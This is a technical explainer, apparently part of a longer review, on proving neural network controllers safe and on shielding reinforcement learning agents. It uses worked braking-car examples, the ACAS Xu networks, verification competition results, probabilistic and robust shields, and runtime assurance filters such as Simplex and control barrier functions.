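The computed set includes a collision after the first step and grows by a metre with each later step, although the real car has stopped. Such an *over-approximation* is still sound, meaning that if the computed set never includes a dangerous state, the machine is safe. If the set does include one, the engineer can't tell from it whether the machine is safe.

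Real tools track more of how the command depends on the state, and would get this example exactly right. When the equations of motion are nonlinear, though, each step adds a small error that carries into the next. Splitting the starting set into small boxes reduces the error but takes more computation. To prove that a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables settles at the right height within 5 seconds, the tool CROWN-Reach divided the starting positions and speeds into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. Another tool, CORA, took 33 seconds for the same task. A third, JuliaReach, succeeded only after its team shrank each starting range to a hundredth of its width.

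Mitsch notes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that over-approximation limits these guarantees in practice to a few seconds, which is little use for a flight of several hours. Some benchmark proofs now cover 20 seconds, but that is still short compared with such a flight.

### Certificates learned with the policy

Engineers can avoid following the machine through time if they find a function that makes one step enough. A *barrier function* assigns a number to each state and has two properties. It is positive only in states that meet the safety requirement, and from any state where it is positive, the policy always leads to another such state. A machine that starts with a positive value therefore stays safe forever. For the two-neuron car, the gap itself works as a barrier function, because $g - v$ is greater than 0 whenever $g$ is. (Engineers also use barrier functions to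 correct commands while a machine is running.)

A *Lyapunov function* proves that a machine reaches its goal. It is 0 at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. The car's goal is to rest at a gap of 1, and the function $g - 1$ works for all larger gaps. If the car starts at a gap of 5, the function's values are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. At gaps below 1 the car stands still, so the proof doesn't extend to them.

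Such a function is rarely easy to guess for a real machine, so designers train a second neural network as the certificate, often together with the policy. Training does not guarantee that the certificate is valid, so a verifier has to check its conditions at every state in the region. This check is an open-loop question about the policy, certificate and machine model combined.

If the check fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, and the designer can train again with that state included. Suppose the car's controller runs only every 2.5 seconds. At a gap of 2 metres, the car drives 2.5 metres before the next decision and hits the obstacle, as it does from every gap between about 1.67 and 2.5 metres. Retraining has to make the network more cautious. For example, the car could stand still up to a gap of 2 metres and reach full speed only at 3, which would always leave it at least half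 a metre. The designer repeats the cycle until the verifier finds a proof, though it may never find one. Mitsch also suggests using counterexamples to certify only the regions where the network behaves correctly, or to guard it during operation in the regions where it doesn't. Mitsch further proposes adding the safety margin of each action to the training reward, so that the reward signals danger before a crash.

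Verifiers can now handle small certificates well. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 problems about learned safety certificates for machines with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12, proving six certificates valid and finding counterexamples to the other six. Another set had 80 problems about whether a Lyapunov function is valid for a neural network that flies a simplified quadcopter. Two tools solved all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, while the other tools that scored found only counterexamples. The problems in that set replace the quadcopter's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. This makes the problems easier for ReLU tools, but the proofs then apply to the approximation.

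### Placing a network inside a proved envelope

A different method divides the work between a theorem prover, which reasons about the machine, and a network verifier. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) explains the method with a car much like the one in the two-neuron example. The theorem prover is KeYmaera X, which uses *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for programs that interact with continuous motion.

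The engineer first writes a *control envelope*, a condition that allows every action known to be safe. If at most $T$ seconds pass between decisions, the condition for the two-neuron car is

$$g - Tv > 0$$

so the car can't cover the whole gap before its controller runs again. The theorem prover then shows by induction that any controller that obeys this condition keeps the gap positive forever. Finally, the network verifier checks that the network obeys it at every positive gap. The example network passes for any $T$ below 2 seconds. The result is a closed-loop guarantee with no time limit, and the network verifier never has to deal with motion at all.

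Prebet and colleagues applied this to a network that drives a simulated car on a motorway. Let $x$ and $v$ be the position and speed of the network's car, $x_o$ and $v_o$ those of the car ahead, and $L$ the length of a car. If $b$ is the weakest braking that the network's car can rely on and $B$ the strongest that the other car can manage, the basic condition is

$$x + \frac{v^2}{2b} + L < x_o + \frac{v_o^2}{2B}$$

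If both cars brake, they must stop without touching. At 30 metres per second with $b = 5$, the network's car needs 90 metres to stop. A car ahead travelling at 20 metres per second with $B = 8$ needs 25 metres, so if the cars are 5 metres long, their positions must be more than 70 metres apart. The envelope usually adds the distance the network's car covers before the next decision, unless the network is already braking hard enough.

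The squared speeds are a problem because most network verifiers accepted only linear conditions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists this kind of *limited expressivity* among its open problems. Prebet and colleagues used their own tool, NCubeV, which handles polynomials. General-purpose tools have since begun to support nonlinear conditions. VNN-COMP 2026 introduced a specification format that allows them, and α,β-CROWN returned an answer for all 50 problems in a new nonlinear cruise control set.

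Before checking the network, Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator didn't match its written specification. Its "brake" action lowered a target speed by 5 instead of applying the brakes, so a car driving at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. They trained a new network with real braking and ran the verifier for 3.6 hours. The search found 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment and 3,593 in a variant labelled "braking". For an improved network, it found 4,852 and 8,713. These counts include only the crashes that the search found, so they don't measure how often either network would crash in ordinary driving, but they rule out a proof of safety for both.

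The envelope also rests on assumptions. The proof covers a single lane and two cars, but the network takes in data on up to three more. Prebet and colleagues assumed each of those cars is faster than the one before it, which real motorway traffic doesn't guarantee.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The most famous case in network verification comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that advises an aircraft to turn when another comes too close. Its designers had computed the advice in advance as a table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce an early version of the table in a few megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five inputs that describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft. Its five outputs score the possible advisories, and the system chooses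 the one with the lowest score.

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published *Reluplex*, a solver that splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when it has to. They used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One was that if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The networks became the standard test for new verifiers. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. The property held in 139 combinations and failed in 47.

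All ten properties are open-loop, and none of them states that the aircraft will avoid a collision. A network could give acceptable advice at every moment and still cause a crash, for example by switching between left and right until it was too late to turn. In 2022, Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop, working backwards from collisions to see whether the networks could ever lead an aircraft into one. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favoured the networks. They still found encounters that ended in a collision, even though researchers had been proving properties of these networks for years. The networks came from a research prototype, so the result doesn't show that the ACAS Xu system itself is unsafe.

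VerticalCAS, a related benchmark in Sasaki and colleagues' report, shows what open-loop properties leave out. It uses nine small networks to advise a pilot to climb or descend. In one test, the pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above another, descending at 22.5 feet per second, and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. The tools prove that it does if the pilot follows the advice with medium acceleration, but it comes too close if the pilot responds in the least helpful way the advice allows. The networks are the same in both cases, so no property of the networks alone could distinguish them. Even this closed-loop requirement is an imperfect measure of safety, because a near mid-air collision also requires the aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally, and they are still about 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation when the test ends.

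### What the tools can prove in 2026

Thirteen tools attempted 3,373 open-loop problems in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds per problem for a set of text classifiers to about 20 minutes for the largest image network. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems, the runner-up Vibecheck 92%, PyRAT 79% and the median tool 53%. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

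| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter Lyapunov functions | 275 | 80 | 100% |
| Learned safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Power grid operation | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 99% |
| CIFAR-100 image recognition | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG-16 image recognition | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

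How hard a network is to verify depends on its size, its type and the property being checked. For example, α,β-CROWN solved only 62% of the problems about two vision transformers, even though each had fewer than 80,000 parameters.

An assessor relying on these results also needs to know how often the tools are wrong. Ladner and colleagues count incorrect answers together with answers that lack a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955, many probably caused by a late bug that its author reported. Seven other tools had 180 in total, including one for α,β-CROWN, and Vibecheck had none.

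The most dangerous error is a false proof, and the scoring can easily miss it because a reported proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT may have a better method for such networks, but the contest gives little evidence of whether its proofs are correct, because the designers of that set had removed most problems with known counterexamples.

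Rounding is also a problem, because many verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, while a real network runs on a computer that rounds numbers. On at least one of the nonlinear cruise control problems, α,β-CROWN got full marks for a proof and Vibecheck for a counterexample. The rules allow this when the counterexample violates the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001. An engineer can protect against such cases by proving a slightly stricter requirement than the machine needs. A proof that a separate program can check is better protection against bugs in the verifier, and the organizers hope to require such proofs eventually.

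Closed-loop verification is much further behind. In the 2026 ARCH-COMP category for neural network controllers, four tools attempted 23 versions of 12 benchmarks. No network had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. At least one tool gave a definite answer, safe or unsafe, for 21 of the versions. The two exceptions were a pole balanced on a moving cart, which CORA could verify only for a smaller set of starting states, and a spacecraft docking task. The spacecraft behaves well in simulation, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time" before the required 40 seconds end. JuliaReach could prove the docking controller safe only after halving the range of starting speeds.

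The choice of model can also change the result. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as updating continuously, and in that model the same controller misses the target. Most machines are controlled by a computer that issues commands at intervals, so the result from the other three tools is probably the relevant one.

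Designers can make a neural network controller easier to verify by changing how they train it. One benchmark includes two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle and have the same number of layers and neurons. The designers trained the first on single points, as is usual, and the second on whole sets of possible states. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Another tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the second.

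## Building a shield that blocks unsafe actions

Verification tools scale poorly to large networks because they have to analyse the network itself. A shield avoids this because its designer works out which actions are safe in each state, and the learned policy chooses among them. The policy can therefore be any size and can keep changing during training.

### From a model to a list of allowed actions

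Building a shield used to take expertise in formal methods and a lot of custom programming. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes shields and connects them to standard reinforcement learning software.

The designer starts by reducing the model to what affects safety. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone, whose destination and surrounding temperature don't affect whether it hits a building. The braking car's policy might use camera images and a route, but its shield needs only the gap and the speed. This often makes it feasible to compute a shield when computing the whole controller would be too much work.

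TempestPy then computes the *risk* of every action in every state. This is the probability of violating the requirement if the machine takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The designer sets a limit, and the shield allows the actions whose risk doesn't exceed it.

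If the car's brakes always work, every risk is either 0 or 1, and the safe set determines the allowed actions. The smallest safe gaps at speeds 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1, 2 and 4 cells. Since the car also moves forward by as many cells as its next speed, the shield allows a next speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 only when the current gap is at least 1, 2, 4 or 7 cells, respectively.

The designer also has to write a translation function, which turns each sensor reading into a state of the model. This function is easy to get wrong. If the real gap is 6.8 cells, the function must round down to 6, because rounding up to 7 would allow a next speed of 3.

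Some requirements depend on the past as well as the present, so the shield needs memory. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry, and whose valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. An open valve can add 2 litres per second, so the shield blocks opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The combined game for the tank and its requirement has 602 states because it must track both the water level and how recently the valve moved. Computing the shield took less than a second.

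### Limiting the choice or correcting it

A *pre-shield* gives the policy a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A *post-shield* checks the policy's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. At a gap of 6 and speed 2, the car's pre-shield would offer only braking and holding speed. If the policy chose to accelerate, a post-shield would send the car a different command, such as holding speed.

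A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that can't be retrained. According to *Follow the STARs*, a policy that learned with a pre-shield must be recomputed after any change to the system or the specification, while with a post-shield it is often enough to replace the shield.

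Post-shields can interfere with learning, though. If the policy chooses to accelerate and the shield makes the car hold its speed, the learning program needs a rule for assigning the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the unsafe action or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the policy may learn to accelerate toward obstacles, because the shield always replaces that command with a safe one. Neither option guarantees that the policy is safe by itself, so the shield has to stay on after training. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the machine carried out.

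How the shield chooses a replacement action also matters. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a robot that had to visit two regions of a small grid without hitting walls or a moving opponent. In some versions, the policy ranked three actions and the post-shield used the highest-ranked safe one. Only the version with three ranked actions and no punishment found the best route. Pre-shields avoid much of this problem. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that agents trained with a pre-shield outperformed those with a post-shield, and that one pre-shielded strategy was much simpler because the agent had never explored the unsafe regions.

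Shields often speed up learning. Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent to cross a grid while an adversary tried to catch it. With a shield that allowed no risk, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. Without one, it never learned to avoid the adversary, and its rewards stayed low. Avoiding capture is the main difficulty in a task like this, and the shield handles it in advance. The benefit may be smaller where safety is a minor part of the task. Alshiekh and colleagues found that a shield made no difference to an agent's score in the submarine game Seaquest, although it prevented all violations of two safety rules. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a restrictive shield can slow learning, since an agent can sometimes learn things in unsafe states that it can use elsewhere.

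### When the brakes can fail

The shields described so far are *absolute*, meaning they allow an action only if a violation can still be avoided whatever happens next in the model. If the brakes can fail any number of times in the model, an absolute shield never lets the car move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that take probabilities into account and can tolerate a small risk.

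Suppose that each braking command fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and that a failure leaves the speed unchanged. At a gap of 4 and speed 3, the car has no room to spare. It has to brake successfully three times in a row, so even the best policy has a crash risk of

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$$

At a gap of 7 and speed 3, holding speed leads to exactly that state, so the risk of holding is also 27.1%. If the car brakes instead, it has a 90% chance of reaching a gap of 5 at speed 2, where the lowest possible risk is 1.1%. Otherwise it ends up at a gap of 4 and speed 3. The risk of braking is therefore

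$$0.9 \times 0.011 + 0.1 \times 0.271 = 3.7\%$$

With a limit of 5%, the shield allows braking but blocks holding speed, which the shield for perfect brakes allowed. The table gives the smallest gap at which each shield lets the car hold a given speed or accelerate to it.

| | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect brakes, no risk allowed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Brakes fail 10% of the time, 5% limit | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
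| Brakes fail 10% of the time, 1% limit | 1 | 3 | 8 | never |

The 1% limit rules out speed 3 because the car would need a gap of 13, and the model's road has only 12 cells.

The limit thus determines how well the machine can do its job. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a simulated drone that delivers packages between buildings. In each cell, there is a 5% chance that the wind pushes it off course. They computed risks over the next 20 steps, because even a very unlikely accident will eventually happen over an unlimited time. An unshielded agent took the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. With a limit of 3% or 5%, the agent still flew between the buildings but slightly further away from them. With a limit of 0, it flew all the way around and received a lower reward. The agents with the 3% and 5% limits also learned faster and received more reward than the unshielded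 one.

### Why small risks add up

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose the braking car meets ten obstacles, one after another, and each time holds speed 3 at a gap of 10. The gap shrinks to 7, and the car then brakes with a crash risk of 3.7%. The 5% shield allows this every time, because the car could always drive more carefully, or stop, once it has dealt with the current obstacle. But the probability of at least one crash is $1 - 0.963^{10}$, or about 31%.

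Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge and accept this problem. They point out that the alternative, blocking actions because of earlier risks, penalizes an agent for dangers it has already escaped, and that such policies are hard to compute. Their position is reasonable for a drone that can tolerate a 5% risk per manoeuvre, but it isn't much use to an assessor who has to approve a total accident rate.

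A shield that limits how much risk each action may add can fail to reduce the overall risk. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), one of the agents manages the power of a battery-driven device and tries to serve as many requests as possible. Without a shield, it reaches a forbidden state with probability 47.9%. A shield of this kind, meant to keep that probability below 1%, allowed every action, so the probability stayed at 47.9%.

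They also proved that no shield can solve this problem perfectly. For example, a machine might toss a coin and then have a choice between a safe action and a fatal one, with the total probability of failure limited to 50%. A policy that picks the fatal action after only one of the two outcomes meets this limit, but a policy that picks it after both always fails. When the coin lands on heads, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done after tails. If the shield allows the fatal action after both outcomes, it permits a policy that always fails. If it blocks the action after either outcome, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

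Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that always respect the total limit and allow as much as they can within it. Their method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the agent's attempted actions, adds one choice at a time to the permitted set, and calculates the highest total risk that any permitted policy could cause. If that risk exceeds the limit, the method removes the choice. The order matters because a useless choice added early can use up the risk allowance that a useful one needs later.

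The method also works without a log. The shield can start by allowing only the safest actions, then expand after each *episode*, or complete run of the task, to allow riskier ones. Heck and colleagues prove that expanding the shield in the middle of an episode can allow an unsafe policy, even though each new version of the shield is safe.

The table shows their results for a simulated delivery drone whose policy ignores safety, with a total limit of 20%.

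| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 20.7% |
| Limit on each action | 24.0% | 100% |
| Total limit, built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Total limit, built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |

The shields with a total limit are slower and use more memory. On this drone, the version built during operation handled about 700 decisions per second and used about 430 megabytes of additional memory. The shield that allows only the safest actions handled 2,700 decisions per second and used 2 megabytes. Most of the log-based shields needed around 40,000 construction steps to approach their final performance. None of this would be a problem for a delivery drone with a decent computer, but the largest model tested had only 87,000 states.

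### Probabilities that nobody knows exactly

All these calculations assume the designer knows how often the brakes fail. If the true failure rate is 20% instead of 10%, the risk of braking at a gap of 7 and speed 3 is 13.6%, almost four times what the shield calculates.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with a range estimated from data and computes the shield for the worst values in that range. If engineers test the brakes 100 times and record 10 failures, the paper's statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, puts the true failure rate between 4.9% and 17.6% with 95% confidence. A *robust shield* has to allow for a failure rate of 17.6%.

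| Braking tests | Failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Risk of braking at gap 7, speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 17.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10.6% | 4.1% |

After 1,000 tests with the same observed failure rate, the robust estimate is still just above the 5% limit. More data makes the shield less restrictive by ruling out the worst possibilities.

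The same method also limits the total risk, by means of a *violation budget*. The agent starts with the whole permitted probability of failure, say 5%. With each action, it also declares how much of the budget it assigns to each possible outcome. The average over the outcomes, calculated with the worst plausible probabilities, must not exceed what it had before. If the braking car takes a 3.7% risk at the first obstacle, a crash counts as a violation probability of 1, so the budget $b$ that remains if it survives must satisfy

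$$0.037 \times 1 + 0.963 \times b \le 0.05$$

This leaves about 1.4%, too little to take the same risk at the second obstacle.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This does not contradict the coin-toss argument, because the two kinds of shield have different information. Heck and colleagues' shield can use only the agent's past and present choices, while in the violation-budget method the agent must declare before the toss whether it reserves the risk for heads or for tails.

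The team tested the shields on media streaming, a grid with bombs and a version of Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. Shields based on simple estimates earned good rewards but often broke the safety limit when they had a small or moderate number of samples. The robust shields stayed within the limit in the tests. They earned less at first, and in one version of Pacman the smallest samples were not enough to construct a shield. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the tests are weak evidence for the exact safety level. The proof is much stronger evidence if its assumptions hold.

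The assumption that brake failures are independent deserves particular care. Suppose that 10% of roads are icy and that the brakes never work on them but always work elsewhere. Tests on randomly chosen roads would still show a failure rate of 10%. But the failures would no longer be independent, and braking at a gap of 7 and speed 3 would lead to a crash 10% of the time instead of 3.7%. Narrowing the range around 10% would not reveal the error. The designer would have to add the road surface to the model.

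Other shields change their safety model, specification or risk limit while the agent learns. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) infers the safety model from the agent's experience, so nobody has to write it beforehand. But an inferred model is only approximate, and it is weakest early in training, when the agent most needs protection. Georgescu and colleagues repair the specification when one of its assumptions fails. Könighofer and colleagues suggest tightening the risk limit when an agent starts to approach unsafe regions and relaxing it as the agent becomes more proficient.

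### When the machine misjudges its state

A shield can also fail because it receives the wrong state. If a sensor reports a gap of 7 when the gap is 6, the shield for perfect brakes allows a next speed of 3, and from there the car can no longer stop in time.

The cautious solution is to track every state consistent with the observations so far and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combined such shields with reinforcement learning. The number of possible sets of states grows exponentially. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* notes that computing a policy for the underlying problem, reaching a goal while avoiding danger, is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take exponential time. In practice, logical constraint solvers can handle many cases. *Compositional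 shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) builds the shield from smaller connected ones, which limits how many possible states each must track.

This kind of shield ignores how likely each state is. If a camera occasionally mistakes one position for another, the shield has to treat both as possible, however rare the mistake. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) shows that such a shield may be too conservative to be usable. Scarbro and Mangal use labelled test data to estimate a range for how often each kind of perception error occurs, then calculate a range for the probability that the machine is in each state.

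They work through a small example with two hidden states, which could be a dry road and an icy one. Before the camera reports anything, the probability that the road is dry is between 40% and 60%. The camera reports "dry" with a probability of 70% to 90% on a dry road and 20% to 40% on an icy one. After such a report, the lowest probability of a dry road is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = 53.8\%$$

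and the highest, from the opposite ends of the ranges, is 87.1%. If an action is safe only on a dry road and the designer requires 60% certainty, the shield blocks it, because the true probability might be only 53.8%.

Scarbro and Mangal tested the method on four problems, including an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. The version with a guarantee was practical only for the smaller models. A faster version, which samples possible beliefs instead of bounding all of them, handled larger models but has no guarantee. The guarantee holds only while the camera's error rates stay within the estimated ranges, and fog could easily push them outside those ranges if the test data didn't include it.

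### Getting stuck, standing still and running out of memory

A shield must never block every action. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their absolute shields always allow at least one, because every state in the safe set has an action that leads to another safe state. The proof depends on the model. The shield only has to work in environments that match the model, so if the machine does something the model rules out, their construction treats the game as won and the shield allows every action from then on. This makes sense mathematically, but it leaves the machine unprotected once events have shown the model to be wrong.

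Designers can choose a better response. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing, for any state outside the region the shield covers. When every available action exceeds the risk limit, TempestPy's pre-shield falls back on the least risky ones. Under this rule, the car would brake at a gap of 4 and speed 3, because braking has the lowest available risk, 27.1%.

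A safety shield also lets the braking car stand still forever. Sometimes a designer can solve this by making the shield block actions that would make the goal unreachable, such as a drone using up the charge it needs to reach its destination. This works only if the policy eventually tries the remaining actions. If it might not, the shield has to push it toward the goal, and it is hard to say when. Any intervention may come too early, because the policy might have gone there by itself a moment later.

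*Follow the STARs* proposes a gradual solution for policies that choose actions at random according to probabilities. The shield records which moves make progress toward the goal and how often the machine has neglected them, then raises their probabilities accordingly. An adjustable parameter controls how much it raises them. For example, a robot with a full battery might follow its own policy almost undisturbed, while one with a low battery would head for the charger at once. Using the method requires knowing which states can follow which, but not how likely each transition is. The researchers tested it on a factory robot in a simulation where an operator could add goals or walls during a run.

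The last problem is the size of the model. TempestPy's developers acknowledge that it can handle only small state spaces because it lists every state. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

A shield can avoid this by searching ahead from the current state while the machine runs, instead of using a table. In 2021, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues did this for Atari games, using only the game emulator as a model. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games and found that the best available agents violated most of them. A shield that searched a limited number of steps ahead made the agents safer overall. But too short a search can miss an unavoidable collision. If the braking car holds speed 3 at a gap of 6, a search two steps ahead finds no collision, because the car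 can still reach a gap of 1 at speed 2. A search three steps ahead finds that the car will then hit the obstacle whatever it does. Three steps are always enough for this car with perfect brakes, but a heavier vehicle would need more, and without computing the safe set a designer may not know how many.

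## Safety filters for vehicles and aircraft

When a machine's states and commands both vary continuously, engineers use a *safety filter* rather than a table of allowed actions. The filter changes a command as the machine nears the edge of its safe set. It can switch to a simple trusted controller, make the smallest correction that keeps the machine safe, or blend the trusted controller's command with the original. All three are forms of *runtime assurance*, which covers any design in which a trusted monitor can override an untrusted controller during operation. The untrusted controller can be a neural network or a person, since the filter uses only the machine's state and the proposed command.

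### Switching to a backup

In the Simplex architecture, a *decision module* monitors an untrusted controller and switches control to a *backup controller* when necessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a separation of "capability" from "authority", in which the learned controller proposes actions and the decision module determines whether the machine executes them.

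Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a small rover whose backup controller starts by braking as hard as it can. The rover's top speed is 0.8 metres per second and it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so from top speed it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{0.8^2}{2 \times 1.6} = 0.2 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. The designers also want 0.2 metres of clearance and allow 0.01 metres for obstacles that stick out between two sensors. At top speed, the backup can therefore take over safely only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. Every 0.1 seconds, the decision module simulates the proposed command for one step and switches to the backup if the rover would end up too close. Since the rover covers 0.08 metres per step at top speed, it switches when an obstacle straight ahead is less than 0.49 metres away.

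A backup's *recoverable region* is the set of states from which it can keep the machine safe. This region can be much smaller than the safe set. A rover might be able to avoid an obstacle 0.3 metres away by swerving, but that doesn't help if its backup only brakes.

The original Simplex design left the backup in charge until someone re-enabled the other controller, so a machine could lose all the benefits of its learned policy after a single mistake. If control returns as soon as it is safe, the machine may switch rapidly back and forth, which Hobbs and colleagues call *chatter*. They warn that chatter can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. Phan and colleagues' rover returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another switch for the next four steps. For other machines, Phan and colleagues simulate the learned controller first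 and return control only if it would not trigger another switch within a set time.

### The smallest correction

With a *control barrier function*, the filter can correct a command that is only slightly too fast instead of braking to a halt. The function uses the same idea as the barrier functions that designers train alongside a neural network, but it limits each command during operation.

Take a vehicle that directly commands its speed $u$ towards an obstacle. Let $h$ be the spare gap, meaning the distance to the obstacle minus the distance the vehicle must keep from it. Driving at speed $u$ shrinks the spare gap at the same rate, so $\dot h = -u$, where the dot means rate of change. The barrier condition limits how fast $h$ may fall:

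$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u \le \alpha h$$

The designer chooses $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the vehicle may drive at up to 10 metres per second when the spare gap is 20 metres and up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres, and it may not advance when the gap is 0. If it always drives as fast as the condition allows, the spare gap after $t$ seconds is $h_0 e^{-\alpha t}$, where $h_0$ is the gap at the start. A gap of 20 metres shrinks to 7.4 metres after two seconds and 13 centimetres after ten, but never reaches 0.

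*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (2023) gives the general version. A function $h$ qualifies if, in every state where it is at least 0, the machine has some available command that satisfies the condition. Any controller that always satisfies it, and whose commands don't jump abruptly as the state changes, then keeps the machine in the set. The filter picks the command closest to the one requested:

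$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

For the vehicle above, the filter chooses the lower of the requested speed and $\alpha h$. At a spare gap of 20 metres, it leaves a request for 8 metres per second unchanged and reduces a request for 15 metres per second to 10.

The advantage over switching is clearer when the machine can also move sideways, as in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields* (2020). The condition there limits only the robot's speed towards the obstacle. Suppose a robot has a spare gap of 4 metres and its controller commands 5 metres per second at 60 degrees to the direction of the obstacle. The robot would approach the obstacle at 2.5 metres per second, above the limit of 2. The filter reduces this to 2 and leaves the sideways speed of 4.3 metres per second unchanged, so the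 robot curves around the obstacle instead of stopping.

The same condition also corrects small violations. If $h$ is −1 metre, the vehicle has to back away at 0.5 metres per second or more. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) simulates an object that starts 2 metres from a wall when the safe distance is 3 metres. The filter gradually moves it back towards 3 metres.

That paper also points out that few mechanical systems can set their speed directly. Most apply forces, and their speed changes only as fast as those forces allow, so the simple rule can fail. At a spare gap of 50 metres, the rule allows 25 metres per second, but a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 62.5 metres to stop from that speed. Some robots accept speed commands and leave the forces to a built-in controller. For these, *Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that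 the guarantee carries over to the real robot if it follows the commanded speed closely enough.

For a car, the designer can fix the rule by subtracting the braking distance from the spare gap. Such a formula is much harder to write for an aircraft, which cannot stop and has limits on how quickly it can roll and how hard it can pull up.

### A safe set from a simulated manoeuvre

The designer can let the filter simulate a backup manoeuvre from the machine's current state instead of writing the formula. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for a fighter jet. In the simulation, the machine must meet every requirement throughout the manoeuvre and finish in a *backup set*, a small set of states in which the backup controller is known to keep it safe indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a car could end the manoeuvre standing still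 in a safe place. An aircraft can end it flying in circles, and a spacecraft can end it coasting along a safe orbit.

If $h$ measures the margin to the limits, $h_b$ the margin inside the backup set, and $x_b(t)$ is the simulated state after $t$ seconds, then the overall safety margin is

$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{h_b\big(x_b(T)\big),\ \min_{0 \le t \le T} h\big(x_b(t)\big)\Big\}$$

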